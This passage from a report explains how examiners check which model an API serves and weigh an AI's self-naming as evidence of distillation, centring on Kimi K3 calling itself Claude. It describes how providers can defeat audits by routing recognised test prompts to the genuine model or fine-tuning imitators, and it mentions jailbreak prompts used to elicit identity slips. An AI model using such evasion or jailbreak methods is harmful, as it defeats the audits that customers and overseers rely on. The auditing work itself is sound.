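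Suppose two answers from the trusted copy agree at 12 positions on average, two answers from the service agree at 14, and an answer from each agree at 10. The difference is 12 + 14 − (2 × 10) = 6. If one unaltered model had produced both samples, the three averages would be about equal and the difference would be close to zero. The random splits show how far from zero it would be by chance.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on models that they had altered themselves. With ten answers per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, its median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) was 77.4% against quantization and watermarking (adding a hidden statistical pattern to the text). The test did better when a different model wrote the answers. Using only the characters in the answers, it detected every swap except some within Meta's Llama family, where it distinguished the 8-billion-weight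 version of Llama 3.1 from the 70-billion-weight version 75% of the time.

They then tested 31 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider) that offered four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost at most a dollar. The results are now mainly of historical interest because providers have moved on to other models. The test detects any change in the distribution of answers, including one caused by compression, unusual sampling settings or a hidden prompt. Some of the changes were large. The answers from Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5-Turbo's did, but this does not show that Perplexity was serving a different model. Liang had co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers, and Together's endpoints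 passed every test. The paper discloses this connection, and according to the paper, Together saw none of the results before publication.

A later test, the rank-based uniformity test of Zhu and colleagues, needs fewer answers from the service. As *DiFR* (2025) describes it, the test takes one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a local copy of the model, then checks where the service's answer ranks among them by probability under the local copy. If the two are the same model, every rank should be equally common over many prompts. The test can't be used on closed models such as Claude, because the examiner needs the local copy's token probabilities.

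### Identifying the model from its answers

A two-sample test can show that the service is not serving the advertised model as published, but it cannot identify the model that is answering. LLMmap, an earlier method by Pasquini and colleagues, attempts to identify it. The examiner asks many known models a fixed set of carefully chosen questions and stores a numerical summary of each model's answers. The examiner then asks the unknown service the same questions and looks for the known model with the closest summary. The result does not depend on the model's own claim about its identity.

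Zhang and colleagues ran LLMmap on 24 endpoints at the three resellers. Eleven matched a model other than the advertised one, and three more matched the right model at an unusually large distance. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini matched Qwen2.5-7B more closely than OpenAI's own GPT-4o-mini matched its stored summary, which is fairly good evidence that the reseller was serving Qwen. Two resellers' versions of GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small model from the Chinese company Zhipu, but at distances of 20.9 and 23.5, compared with 13.1 between OpenAI's GPT-5 and its own summary. LLMmap reports the closest model it has on file even if the true model is missing, so these two results are better evidence that the resellers were not serving GPT-5 than that they were serving GLM-4-9B.

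To estimate error rates, Zhang and colleagues set up six endpoints of their own, three serving the advertised model and three serving a substitute. The likelihood ratios in the table are calculated from the measured rates. LLMmap flagged 95% of checks on substitutes and 3% of checks on endpoints serving the advertised model, so its ratio is 95 ÷ 3, or about 32.

| Test | Honest endpoints flagged | Substitutes missed | Ratio in favour of substitution after a flag | Ratio in favour of honesty after a pass |
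|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 3.00% | 5.00% | 32 | 19 |
| Model Equality Testing | 4.67% | 18.67% | 17 | 5 |

At a 3% error rate, 24 endpoints that all served the advertised model would produce fewer than one false flag on average, so chance is unlikely to explain eleven flags. But the trial used only three kinds of substitution, modelled on what LLMmap had already found at the resellers, and LLMmap could recognise every substitute model. Both tests would probably do worse against an unfamiliar model. The table also shows that passing Model Equality Testing is much weaker evidence than failing it, since the test missed nearly one substitute in five.

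### When only some requests go elsewhere

Suppose a provider sends a random 10% of requests to Claude, and Claude always gives its own name. An examiner who asked one question would have a 90% chance of missing the routing, and one who asked 20 would have a 12% chance (0.9²⁰). It would take 29 questions to have a 95% chance of getting at least one answer from Claude. If the provider instead selects requests by user or by tool, as Anthropic alleges DeepSeek did, asking more questions from an account whose requests aren't routed to Claude doesn't help.

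Partial routing is hard to detect statistically because honest providers also differ from one another in precision, software and sampling settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to distinguish model substitution from these ordinary differences. A change in settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is, shifts the answers as a whole, while a substitute model writes some answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to produce at any temperature. To find these outliers, API-TAIL collects one answer to each of 200 prompts and scores them with a local copy of the advertised model.

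*API-TAIL* reports a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% on 26 endpoints that served the Qwen or Gemma model they advertised. When a different model wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In those 13 settings, a flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of at least 10. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges. The scoring requires the advertised model's weights, so an examiner could use this test on a service that claims to run an open Kimi model, but not on one that claims to run Claude.

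A provider that expects an audit can try to defeat it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes providers that recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model. An examiner can make this harder by sending ordinary-looking prompts from accounts that resemble real customers'. A provider could also fine-tune a cheap model to imitate an expensive one's answers to the test. GhostPrint, a method cited in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, has defeated fingerprinting audits this way.

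Silent updates create a similar problem, because a service that passes a check may later run another model. Zhang and colleagues caution that their results hold only for the period in which they measured. The safest course is to mix identity questions and test prompts in the same session and save every answer with its date, provider and settings. The saved answers can then serve as the reference sample for checking later whether the model has changed.

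## Asking a model who it is

A screenshot of a model calling itself Claude shows only that the model can give that answer, not how often it does or whether an unrelated model would do the same. Once examiners know which model is answering, they need to question it in a way that others can repeat.

### A questioning protocol

These steps mostly follow the August 2026 survey of 190 models, with some additions.

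1. Write the questions and the scoring rules before asking anything. Otherwise it is easy to keep rewording a question until the model gives the desired answer, and then report only that wording.
2. Leave the system prompt empty and check the token count for hidden text, because models readily take a name from the prompt. The researchers behind *does distilling claude carry the persona with it* told seven models that they were other developers' assistants. In 29 of 38 pairings of model and name, the model accepted the false name at least 90% of the time.
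3. Ask open questions, such as "Who are you?" and "What company made you?", in at least eight wordings. A single wording may trigger a wrong name that the others don't.
4. Ask every question in several languages, including the developer's own. A model can be right in one language and wrong in the next.
5. Start a new conversation for each question, so that one answer can't influence the next.
6. Repeat each question at least five times at the same temperature, in case the first answer is a rare one.
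7. Only then ask leading questions, such as "Are you Claude?". Include other real assistants and a few invented names, to find out how often the model says yes to any name at all.
8. Put the same questions to unrelated models of about the same age. If they also call themselves Claude, the questions or ordinary web text may be enough to produce the name.
9. Save every answer in full, with the date, provider, exact model version and settings. Without these, nobody can tell a mistake by the examiner from a change in the model.

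Scoring rules should separate answers that name the wrong developer from answers that name none. ZenMux's *Data Explorer*, a public dataset from a company that sells access to many developers' models, covered 50,700 answers from 48 models in ten languages as of November 2026. The models named the right developer in 84.5% of answers and another company in 8.2%. In the rest, they gave no usable identity or refused to answer. inclusionAI's Ling-2.6-1T named the right developer in only 18.9% of its answers, but it named another company in 0.3%. Counting every answer without the right name as an error would give Ling-2.6-1T an error rate of 81%.

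The date of the test matters because a developer can change a model's answers within days. *does distilling claude carry the persona with it* reports that when Kimi K3 was asked who it was on July 17, 2026, it claimed to be Claude in four of ten answers. On July 20, it made no such claim in 40 answers. The paper suggests that Moonshot may have changed something on its servers.

The unrelated models used as controls may also have been trained on Claude's outputs, which would make the suspect model's answers look ordinary. For example, Qwen is a natural control in a dispute about Kimi, but in the August survey one of Alibaba's models named Anthropic as its developer, and outsiders can't rule out that it was trained on Claude's outputs. Using several controls from different developers reduces this risk. A model trained before Claude existed avoids it completely, but its training data also lacks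 recent web text.

### Leading questions

A leading question gives the model the name the examiner is looking for. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which a user asked Google's chatbot Bard, in Chinese, whether the Chinese company Baidu had developed it. Bard said yes. It then denied that Google had developed it, and still credited Baidu when the user switched to English. The later answers probably add little evidence to the first, because Bard was continuing a conversation that already contained Baidu's name.

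Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models the same questions about legal texts in several forms. People tend to agree with whatever a survey question suggests, but all five models moved towards "no" when an English either/or question became a yes/no question. They gave that answer between 31% and 203% more often than they had chosen the equivalent option before. Four of the five also leaned towards "no" when asked whether they disagreed, although "no" then meant the opposite. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern. These are older models and the questions weren't about identity, but the result is a reason not to put much weight on "No, I'm not Claude" either.

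The August survey asked models about ten real assistants, leaving out their own family, with questions such as "Are you Claude?" It also asked whether they were Meridian-4, Solace or Cobalt, which are invented names, to measure how often models say yes regardless of their origin. If a model said yes to "Are you Claude?" in 30% of answers and to the invented names in 25%, most of its apparent claims to be Claude would come from a general tendency to say yes.

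Models also accepted some real names much more readily than others. They accepted Qwen most widely, followed by Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, while almost none accepted Mistral or Llama. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* likewise found it easier to convince two models that they were Claude than that they were other assistants. A commenter on *does distilling claude carry the persona with it* suggests that Claude has an advantage because it is also a person's name. An examiner could test this by adding an ordinary first name to the invented names.

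Indirect questions can also produce very different rates. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) hid identity questions in stories, pictures and unrelated tasks, and followed up evasive answers up to three times. Across 16 models, the share of conversations that ended in a false first-person claim ranged from 0% to 82%. For Kimi K2.5 it was 61%, compared with 39% in the March 2026 survey of 102 models, which used mostly plain questions. An examiner should therefore compare a suspect's rate with a control's only if both were questioned in the same style.

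### The first systematic measurement

Li and colleagues describe their 2024 study as the first systematic investigation of what they call identity confusion. They collected identity questions from the internet, had a language model rewrite and expand them into a set of 77, and put them to 27 models. They included questions in languages foreign to the developer, such as Chinese for American models. Seven of the 27 models gave a confused answer.

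The study stopped questioning each model at its first confused answer, so its results do not show how often any model erred. A model that erred once in 77 questions counted the same as one that would have erred every time. The definition of confusion was also broad, and included vague or inaccurate self-descriptions. The most common error was naming the wrong creator, at 63% of cases.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the confused models were copies. They gave the models questions from a public dataset, counted how often nouns, verbs and other parts of speech appeared in the answers, and measured the distance between the resulting profiles. Two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2 were only 0.9 apart, while the confused models differed clearly from the models they had named. They concluded that the confusion came from hallucination, in which a model states something false as though it were fact,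 rather than from reuse or replication.

The evidence supports only part of that conclusion. If a company had been passing off ChatGPT's answers as its own model's, the two profiles should have matched. But a model trained on ChatGPT's outputs can still write differently from ChatGPT, so the test can't rule out distillation. The researchers also assumed that developers were acting in good faith. Their measure was unstable, since DeepSeek's model and Yi-34B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, looked similar on one set of questions but not on another. Calling the error a "hallucination" also doesn't identify which texts taught the model the wrong name.

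The study includes an early example of a developer correcting a model's answers about its identity. Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFLYTEK, had appeared to acknowledge OpenAI as its developer and had sent a user to OpenAI's website for technical details. iFLYTEK blamed overlapping training data. When Li and colleagues tested Spark, it answered every identity question with the same correct paragraph. iFLYTEK could have taught Spark that reply whether or not it had used OpenAI's outputs.

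### The two surveys of 2026

The two LessWrong surveys covered many more models, and they recorded how often each one gave a wrong name.

| | March 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 102 | 190 |
| Questions | 32, in English and Chinese | 8, each in 8 languages |
| Answers per model | 56 | 320 |
| Method of finding names | Keyword search of answers and visible reasoning | GPT-4o-mini extracted the name from each answer |
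| Models that gave another model's name at least once | 36 or 38 | About 60% |

*some models don't identify with their official name*, the report of the March survey, gives both 36 and 38 as the number of models that did not always identify themselves correctly. The right figure is probably 38, or 37% of the 102 models, because the report also lists 64 that always did.

The rise from 37% to about 60% between March and August could be due to the longer survey, even if models became no more confused. If a model gives a wrong name in 0.3% of its answers, and the answers are independent, it has a 15% chance of doing so at least once in 56 answers and a 62% chance in 320.

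In the August survey, about 8% of all answers gave a name other than the model's official one, but the median model did so in under 1% of its answers, or at most three out of 320. A minority of models therefore produced most of the errors. Errors were similarly concentrated in the March survey, where most models made none, but the rates were 77% for DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, 39% for Kimi K2.5 and 27% for Step 3.5 Flash.

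Both surveys counted any name other than the official one as wrong. A model like Composer 2 would therefore be marked wrong for calling itself Kimi, even though the answer would be accurate about its weights. The March survey's keyword search may also have counted some denials, such as "I'm not ChatGPT", as errors, and it included names that appeared only in a model's visible reasoning. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale's reasoning contained the words "As ChatGPT, I should respond".

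### Stable and scattered errors

Two models with the same error rate can make very different errors. The August survey therefore measured the consistency of each model's errors, which is the share of its wrong names that went to the most common one. If 40 of a model's 320 answers are wrong and 38 of those are "Claude", its consistency is 95%. If only ten are "Claude" and the other 30 are spread thinly over a dozen names, its consistency is 25%.

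Kimi K2, K2-0905 and K2.5 scored between about 95% and 100% for consistency, and nearly all their wrong answers named Claude. Ai2's OLMo assistants were similarly consistent in calling themselves ChatGPT. A model called Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers, but it used more than a dozen names, and the most common made up less than half of the total. A model with only one wrong answer always scores 100%, so the measure is meaningless in that case.

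The same calculation on ZenMux's data gives different results for two newer models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash named OpenAI in 77.1% of its answers and any other rival in only 0.3%, so its consistency was above 99%. LongCat-2.5-preview, from the Chinese company Meituan, had a consistency of only 53%. It named Anthropic in 41.2% of its answers, which would look damning if quoted alone, but it gave more than 40 different wrong names, including Ford and Zoom.

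If a model's wrong answers are scattered across many names, it has probably not learned a firm name for itself and produces whichever one seems to fit the prompt. A model that nearly always gives "Claude" as its wrong answer has learned a more specific association, though not necessarily through distillation.

### The language of the question

Across all models in the August survey, wrong names were least common in English and most common in Japanese, but the pattern for a single model can be quite different. Qwen2.5 models made no errors in Chinese but many in Korean, Russian and Spanish. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese. The survey also found an Anthropic model that gave its name as DeepSeek-V3 in Russian, in addition to the one that gave its name as Qwen in Chinese.

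In the March survey, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered in Chinese that its name was ChatGPT and that its developer was DeepSeek. Both answers were wrong, and an examiner who had asked only one of the two questions would not have seen that they contradicted each other.

How often a model names its developer correctly can depend heavily on the language of the question. In ZenMux's data, Tencent's Hy3-preview named the right developer in 98% of answers in simplified Chinese, 59% in English and 1% in French. This is probably because developers write most of their identity examples in their main language, so the model relies on web text in others. That would also fit Claude's errors in Chinese, because Chinese text written by or about assistants is more likely to involve DeepSeek or Qwen. Testing only in English could therefore exaggerate a Chinese model's errors and hide Claude's.

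These patterns don't always hold across tests. ZenMux found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 named Anthropic in every Chinese answer, but in only 84% of French answers and 92% of German and Russian ones. The difference from the March survey could come from the wording, the provider or a change in the software that serves the model.

### What has changed since 2024

Most of the public examples that Li and colleagues collected involved ChatGPT or another GPT model, two involved Baidu's chatbot, and none involved a model calling itself Claude. But by August 2026, ChatGPT and Claude were the names that models most often gave in error.

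Many developers have also become better at teaching models their names. Of the 48 models in ZenMux's data, 16 named the right developer in every answer, including Claude Opus 5.5, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi K2.6 did so in 99.7% of answers, though K2.5, the version before it, had often called itself Claude.

A newer model is not always more reliable, though. DeepSeek V4 Flash named DeepSeek in 96.6% of its answers, while its successor, V4.1 Flash, did so in 8.4%. Models released together can differ too. ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro was always right, but the Code version was right only 55% of the time. An examiner needs results for the exact version in dispute, because the developer's average could be much higher or lower.

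As more developers train their models to give the right name, the absence of wrong names will be even weaker evidence about whose outputs those models learned from.

### How many answers are enough

In a study of Kimi K3, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt used a Qwen model and a GPT model as controls. According to *does distilling claude carry the persona with it*, neither control claimed to be Claude in any of its 48 answers. That is too few answers to show that these models never claim to be Claude.

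If a model gives a wrong name at a true rate of *r*, and its answers are independent, the probability of getting 48 answers without a wrong name is (1 − *r*)^48. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably plausible:

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/48) ≈ 0.06

After 48 answers without a wrong name, the examiner can say with 95% confidence only that the rate of wrong names is below about 6%. Dividing 3 by the number of answers gives nearly the same limit (3 ÷ 48 = 6.25%). Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 answers without a wrong name.

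The usual formula for a standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), is unsuitable here because it gives an error of zero when the observed rate *p* is zero, which wrongly implies certainty. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of large samples approximately follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using such approximations with fewer than a few hundred data points.

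The 6% limit is also too low if the examiner asked the same questions repeatedly. Suppose the 48 answers come from eight wordings, each asked six times. A wording that triggers a wrong name once will probably do so again, so the six answers provide less information than six independent ones would. If all answers to the same wording agree, the sample amounts to eight independent observations, and the upper limit rises to 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or about 31%. The right limit for wordings in general lies between 6% and 31%, depending on how closely repeated answers agree. This problem occurs in practice, as in Greenblatt's results for Kimi K3, where most of the wrong names came from a single wording.

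When a sample contains wrong names, the examiner can use clustered standard errors, which treat all answers to one wording as a group. *evalci* (2026), a paper about a software library for analysing model tests, cites *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the method and says clustered errors can be more than three times as large as ordinary ones. Tripling the standard error has the same effect as cutting the number of independent answers to a ninth.

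Asking 48 different questions once each therefore usually reveals more about how a model generally answers than asking one question 48 times, although some repeats are necessary to see how stable each answer is. Translations help, but they are not fully independent of one another. The August survey's 320 answers per model came from 64 prompts, which were translations of only eight questions. If a model claims to be Claude in six of 48 answers and all six are replies to the same wording, the next step is to try new wordings before drawing any conclusion about the model as a whole.

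## Weighing an identity claim: the case of Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026, and users soon noticed that it sometimes called itself Claude. Within about a week, a White House official accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's most powerful public model to build K3. The official published no evidence, so K3's answers were among the few things outsiders could check.

### The dispute in order

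On July 17, researchers asked K3 who it was, with no system prompt. It answered Kimi six times and Claude four times. None of the six other models they tested gave a wrong name.

Ryan Greenblatt ran a separate study at about the same time. K3 reportedly claimed to be Claude in 7 of 48 answers, or about 15%, while a Qwen model and a GPT model made no such claim in 48 answers each. Most of K3's claims came from one wording of the prompt. Greenblatt also used prefilling, in which the researcher writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. With prefilling, K3 produced dated identifiers such as claude-opus-4-5-20251101, which programmers use to request a particular version of Claude.

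Another tester, whose post appears in thezvi's review *On Kimi K3*, put the rate at one in ten. The three figures are compatible because the samples were small. Four claims in ten answers gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17% to 69%, and seven in 48 gives roughly 7% to 27%.

On July 20, the first group asked again, and none of K3's 40 answers identified it as Claude. If each answer still had a 15% chance of doing so, the probability of that result would be about 0.2% (0.85⁴⁰), so Moonshot had probably changed something. Any company would want to stop its model from giving a rival's name, so the change is not evidence about how Moonshot trained K3.

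On July 22, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable," according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's leading frontier model* (2026). In *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, Chow (2026) notes that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3. In *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman thought it too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models.

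Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied the next day that Fable had become public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that Moonshot had trained a frontier model in 15 days. In *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) also quotes outside experts who called the accusations "political" and "reckless" and pointed out that a model's output is not copyrighted. The copyright argument is about whether distillation is theft, and it could be right even if Moonshot did distil Claude.

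Xian's argument bears on the facts because fifteen days is far too short to pretrain a model with 2.8 trillion weights. But fine-tuning on a set of answers takes much less time, so Moonshot could have trained the model on some of Fable's outputs late in development. The dates also don't rule out that Moonshot used older Claude models.

Moonshot released K3's weights later that month, as a 1.56-terabyte download according to Willison (2026). Anyone with enough hardware can now ask Greenblatt's questions of a copy that Moonshot can't alter, which rules out routing and hidden prompts as explanations for its answers. Moonshot may have retrained the model before releasing it, so a copy that never calls itself Claude would not explain the July answers.

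### Three explanations

One possibility is direct distillation, in which Moonshot sent Claude a large number of requests and trained K3 on the answers. Another is that K3 learned the name from web pages that contain Claude's answers or discuss Claude. Moonshot could also have trained K3 on collections of Claude's answers that somebody else had gathered.

Developers can buy such collections. According to Anthropic, services that resell access to Claude often save their customers' exchanges and sell them to developers, and the Chinese company SenseTime bought such transcripts. Datasets of Claude's reasoning with no clear source also circulate freely on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Training on any of this data is still distillation, but a developer that bought a dataset may never have opened an account with Anthropic. That matters if the developer is accused of using fraudulent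 accounts.

More than one explanation can be true, because any training set with recent web pages includes some of Claude's text. The table therefore compares direct distillation and second-hand data with the case where web text was the only source. The entries are rough judgements, because nobody has measured these probabilities.

| Observation | Direct distillation | Web text only | Second-hand datasets |
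|---|---|---|---|
| K3 called itself Claude in about 15% of answers | Plausible | Less likely | Plausible |
| Most of the claims came from one wording | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible |
| K3 completed dated Claude identifiers | Plausible | Possible, through public code | Plausible |
| K3's chat style differs from Claude's | Somewhat unlikely | Plausible | Somewhat unlikely |
| K3 avoids claiming to be ChatGPT | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible |

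### The rate and the wording

A rate of 15% is some evidence that K3 learned from Claude's answers. In the July experiment with OLMo-3, the base model called itself Claude in 2.8% of answers after fine-tuning on human writing, and in more than half after fine-tuning on Claude's. But K3's rate from web text alone could be well above 2.8%, because its training cutoff is reportedly early 2026 and its pretraining text probably contains more of Claude's writing than OLMo-3's did. The rate also can't show whether K3 was distilled directly from Claude or trained on Claude's answers second-hand, because the text would be the same in both cases.

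All three explanations are consistent with K3 giving the wrong name mostly in response to one wording. Moonshot presumably trained K3 to give its own name, and wherever the wrong name came from, that training may have covered the usual questions but missed an unusual one. The rate of wrong answers is less informative, though, because K3 might have looked almost normal in a test without that wording.

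### The dated identifiers

The identifiers are the most specific evidence. Claude models reportedly do not output their own current identifiers when asked, so K3 is unlikely to have learned them from Claude's descriptions of itself. API logs do include the identifiers, since each answer is listed with the name of the model that produced it. A developer who trained a model on those logs without removing the identifiers could teach it to associate its own answers with them.

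Programmers also write these identifiers into their code, and much of that code is public, so K3 could have learned the string from a code repository. But K3 reportedly produced such identifiers only for Claude, which makes this explanation less likely. Programmers have published plenty of code containing OpenAI's dated identifiers too, so a model that had learned identifiers from code alone should arguably produce both kinds.

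As a control for that comparison, an examiner would have to give the same prefilled openings to several models known not to have trained on Claude's outputs and count how many complete a Claude identifier. If the opening mentions Claude, a model may complete the identifier only because it knows the names of Anthropic's products. Even a strong result would not rule out second-hand data, because purchased API logs include the labels.

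### The writing style

The researchers who questioned K3 on July 17 also measured how often certain phrases and punctuation appeared in its answers to scenarios where it had a reason to lie, such as when an employer asked whether it had finished a task.

| Share of answers containing | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A phrase like "I want to be direct with you" | 88% | 0% | 11% |
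| "genuinely" | 92% | 37% | 56% |
| "I appreciate" | 1% | 0% | 21% |
| An em dash | 0% | 92% | 95% |

K3's style here clearly differs from Claude Sonnet 4.6's. If K3 had learned mainly from Claude's ordinary chat answers, it should have picked up more of these habits, so the result counts somewhat against that kind of distillation. But the researchers chose the markers by hand, and Moonshot may have used a different Claude model or collected mostly programming work, which would affect K3's conversational style less.

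Other observers found more resemblance. thezvi quotes one who thought K3's reasoning followed the same pattern as Claude's, for instance by ending with decisions about formatting. Greenblatt thought K3 worded its values like Claude but reasoned more like OpenAI's models. thezvi also quotes Jan Betley, who found that K3, like Claude, gave a lower probability of the AI bubble bursting when the question was about investing in Anthropic. This test is interesting because a developer who removed Claude's name from the training data would probably not think to remove this preference, but it is a single finding.

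The name a model gives itself may reveal little about its style. Zhipu's GLM 5.2 gave its own name in all ten runs with an empty system prompt, but when the researchers told it that it was Claude, phrases like "I want to be direct with you" rose from 12% to 42% of its answers. The same instruction barely changed K3's style, and K3 accepted the name only five times out of ten. An examiner who relied on identity claims would have suspected K3 and cleared GLM, although GLM had learned more about how Claude is supposed to talk. GLM also said "I appreciate" in 61% of answers when told it was Claude, compared with 1% for Sonnet, so it may have learned a caricature of Claude from the web.

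### The avoidance of ChatGPT's name

K3 wrongly calls itself Claude more often than ChatGPT, even though people mention ChatGPT online far more often. This may be only weak evidence against web text as the source of the wrong name, because Moonshot had probably trained K3 not to call itself ChatGPT, a mistake that is a well-known embarrassment for open models. OpenAI appeared in K3's hidden reasoning as a creator to avoid claiming about three times as often as Anthropic did.

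Suppose, using invented figures, that web text alone would lead a model to name ChatGPT in 80% of its errors about its identity, Claude in 10% and other models in the remaining 10%. If the developer then trains the model never to say ChatGPT, and the other errors stay as they were, Claude's share rises from 10% to 50% even though the model has learned nothing new about Claude. K3's choice of Claude over ChatGPT is therefore weaker evidence of distillation than the same choice would be from a model without this training.

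### Why a distiller might leave the name in

Many people who doubted that Moonshot had distilled Claude argued that the company would have replaced "Claude" with "Kimi" in the data. This is easy except where "Claude" refers to someone else, such as the mathematician Claude Shannon, and a cheap language model could check those cases. On this view, a model that calls itself Claude is more likely to have picked up the name by accident.

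The objection is right that careful distillers leave less evidence. Replacing the name lowers the probability that a distilled model calls itself Claude, which is the numerator of the likelihood ratio. Suppose that 60% of distilled models call themselves Claude if the developer leaves the name in the training data, and 10% do if the developer replaces it. The second figure is above zero because students can acquire a teacher's name from data that never mention it. Suppose also that 5% of undistilled models call themselves Claude. If no distiller replaced the name, the ratio would be 12 (60 ÷ 5). If three-quarters of them did, 22.5% of distilled models would call themselves Claude (0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 10%), and the ratio would fall to 4.5. If every distiller did, it would still be 2 (10 ÷ 5).

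Moonshot also had good reason to remove a rival's name from web pages and purchased datasets, and to train K3 to say "Kimi" wherever the rival's name came from. K3's answers show that this failed at least some of the time. Every explanation requires some carelessness, so carelessness alone does not favour web text over distillation.

### From ratios to odds

Suppose an examiner starts with a 30% probability that Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's outputs. The table shows how three possible likelihood ratios would change that probability. The last column shows how many undistilled models the examiner would have to test, without finding one that calls itself Claude as often as K3 did, to justify each ratio with 95% confidence. It assumes that 40% of distilled models call themselves Claude that often. All the inputs are illustrative.

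| Likelihood ratio | Resulting probability | Undistilled models needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46% | 14 |
| 4 | 63% | 29 |
| 10 | 81% | 74 |

A ratio of 4, for example, requires that no more than 10% of undistilled models behave like K3. If 10% did, the probability of finding none among 29 undistilled models tested would be 0.9²⁹, or just under 5%.

Even if both of Greenblatt's controls were undistilled, finding no claims in either is compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 78% of undistilled models behaving like K3 (1 − 0.05^(1/2)). The ratio could then be as low as 40 ÷ 78, or about 0.5, which would make K3's answers evidence against distillation. A ratio that low is very unlikely given what else is known about language models, but two controls can't rule it out.

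The 48 answers from each control make this problem easy to miss. If K3 and one of the controls had the same underlying rate and all answers were independent, a difference as large as seven against zero would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. This is good evidence that K3 differs from that control, but it doesn't show why. Asking the same control another thousand questions wouldn't explain the difference, so the examiner needs more models.

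The controls must also be undistilled. Suppose 40% of models distilled from Claude call themselves Claude and 10% of undistilled models do, so the true ratio is 4. An examiner collects 100 models from the market as controls, unaware that 30 of them were distilled from Claude. Twelve of those 30 and seven of the other 70 call themselves Claude, or 19% of the controls. The examiner would calculate a ratio of 40% ÷ 19%, or about 2.1, and raise a 30% prior to only 47% instead of 63%. If every control had been distilled from Claude, the ratio would be 1 and the evidence would seem uninformative.

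Greenblatt's Qwen control may have had this problem. Anthropic says that Alibaba used transcripts of Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. If the control was one of these models and the allegation is true, its 48 answers came from a distilled model that does not call itself Claude, so they should reduce the numerator rather than count in the denominator.

Since outsiders rarely know how a commercial model was trained, the most reliable controls are models that examiners train themselves. An examiner can fine-tune one copy of a recent base model on answers written by people and another copy on Claude's answers. The examiner then knows how the two copies differ, but the comparison is still imperfect, because the base model may already have been trained on Claude's text and neither copy will have had K3's extensive post-training.

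### An earlier attempt to score distillation

In January 2025, Lee and colleagues had already tried to use identity slips to measure distillation, in *Distillation Quantification for Large Language Models*. They used jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's training, to get models to contradict known facts about their identity, and gave higher scores to models that did so more often. A separate measure compared the content and style of different models' answers. They concluded that most well-known models showed a high degree of distillation, except Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao.

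The identity score has no baseline from models known to be undistilled, so it can't show how many slips distillation adds. The paper also found that base models scored higher than finished assistants, even though developers often add a teacher's answers in post-training, which should raise a measure of distillation. This suggests that the score partly measures how thoroughly a developer has taught the model its own name. If so, a developer could distil a rival's model, add a few hundred identity examples and get a lower score than a developer who did neither.

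Later evidence also weakens Claude's good result. In the March 2026 survey *some models don't identify with their official name*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave two rivals' names as its own in Chinese.

### Evidence about Claude and evidence about Fable

Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable in particular. The identifier K3 produced is for Claude Opus 4.5 and is dated November 2025, eight months before Fable became public. A model trained on Opus 4.5 logs could produce it whether or not Moonshot later added Fable's outputs. The absence of a Fable identifier would be only weak evidence against the accusation, because student models often name an older version of their teacher.

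To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose there is a 10% probability that Moonshot used Fable's outputs, a 20% probability that it used only other Claude models' outputs, and a 70% probability that it used none. Suppose also that the evidence is ten times as probable if Moonshot used Claude outputs as if it didn't, and equally probable whichever Claude model it used. The evidence then raises the probability that Moonshot used some Claude model from 30% to 81%, but raises the probability that it used Fable only from 10% to 27%. An accusation that Moonshot used Fable would therefore probably be wrong, even though Moonshot probably used some Claude model.

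thezvi considered it likely that much of the distilled material did come from Fable. One argument discussed there is that testers found K3 surprisingly weak at cybersecurity, which would make sense if its teacher refused such tasks, as Fable often does. But the person who suggested this had seen the same weakness in other open models, so it hardly distinguishes a student of Fable from any other open model.

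Anthropic's account gives the Fable claim little support. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that only one distillation case had involved Fable or its more powerful Mythos-class models. It describes only Zhipu as targeting Fable, and says Zhipu gave up because of Fable's safeguards. In its section on Moonshot, Anthropic names only Opus. Moonshot could still have obtained Fable's answers through a reseller that Anthropic had not linked to the company, and the White House may have had other information.

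### What Anthropic's account records add

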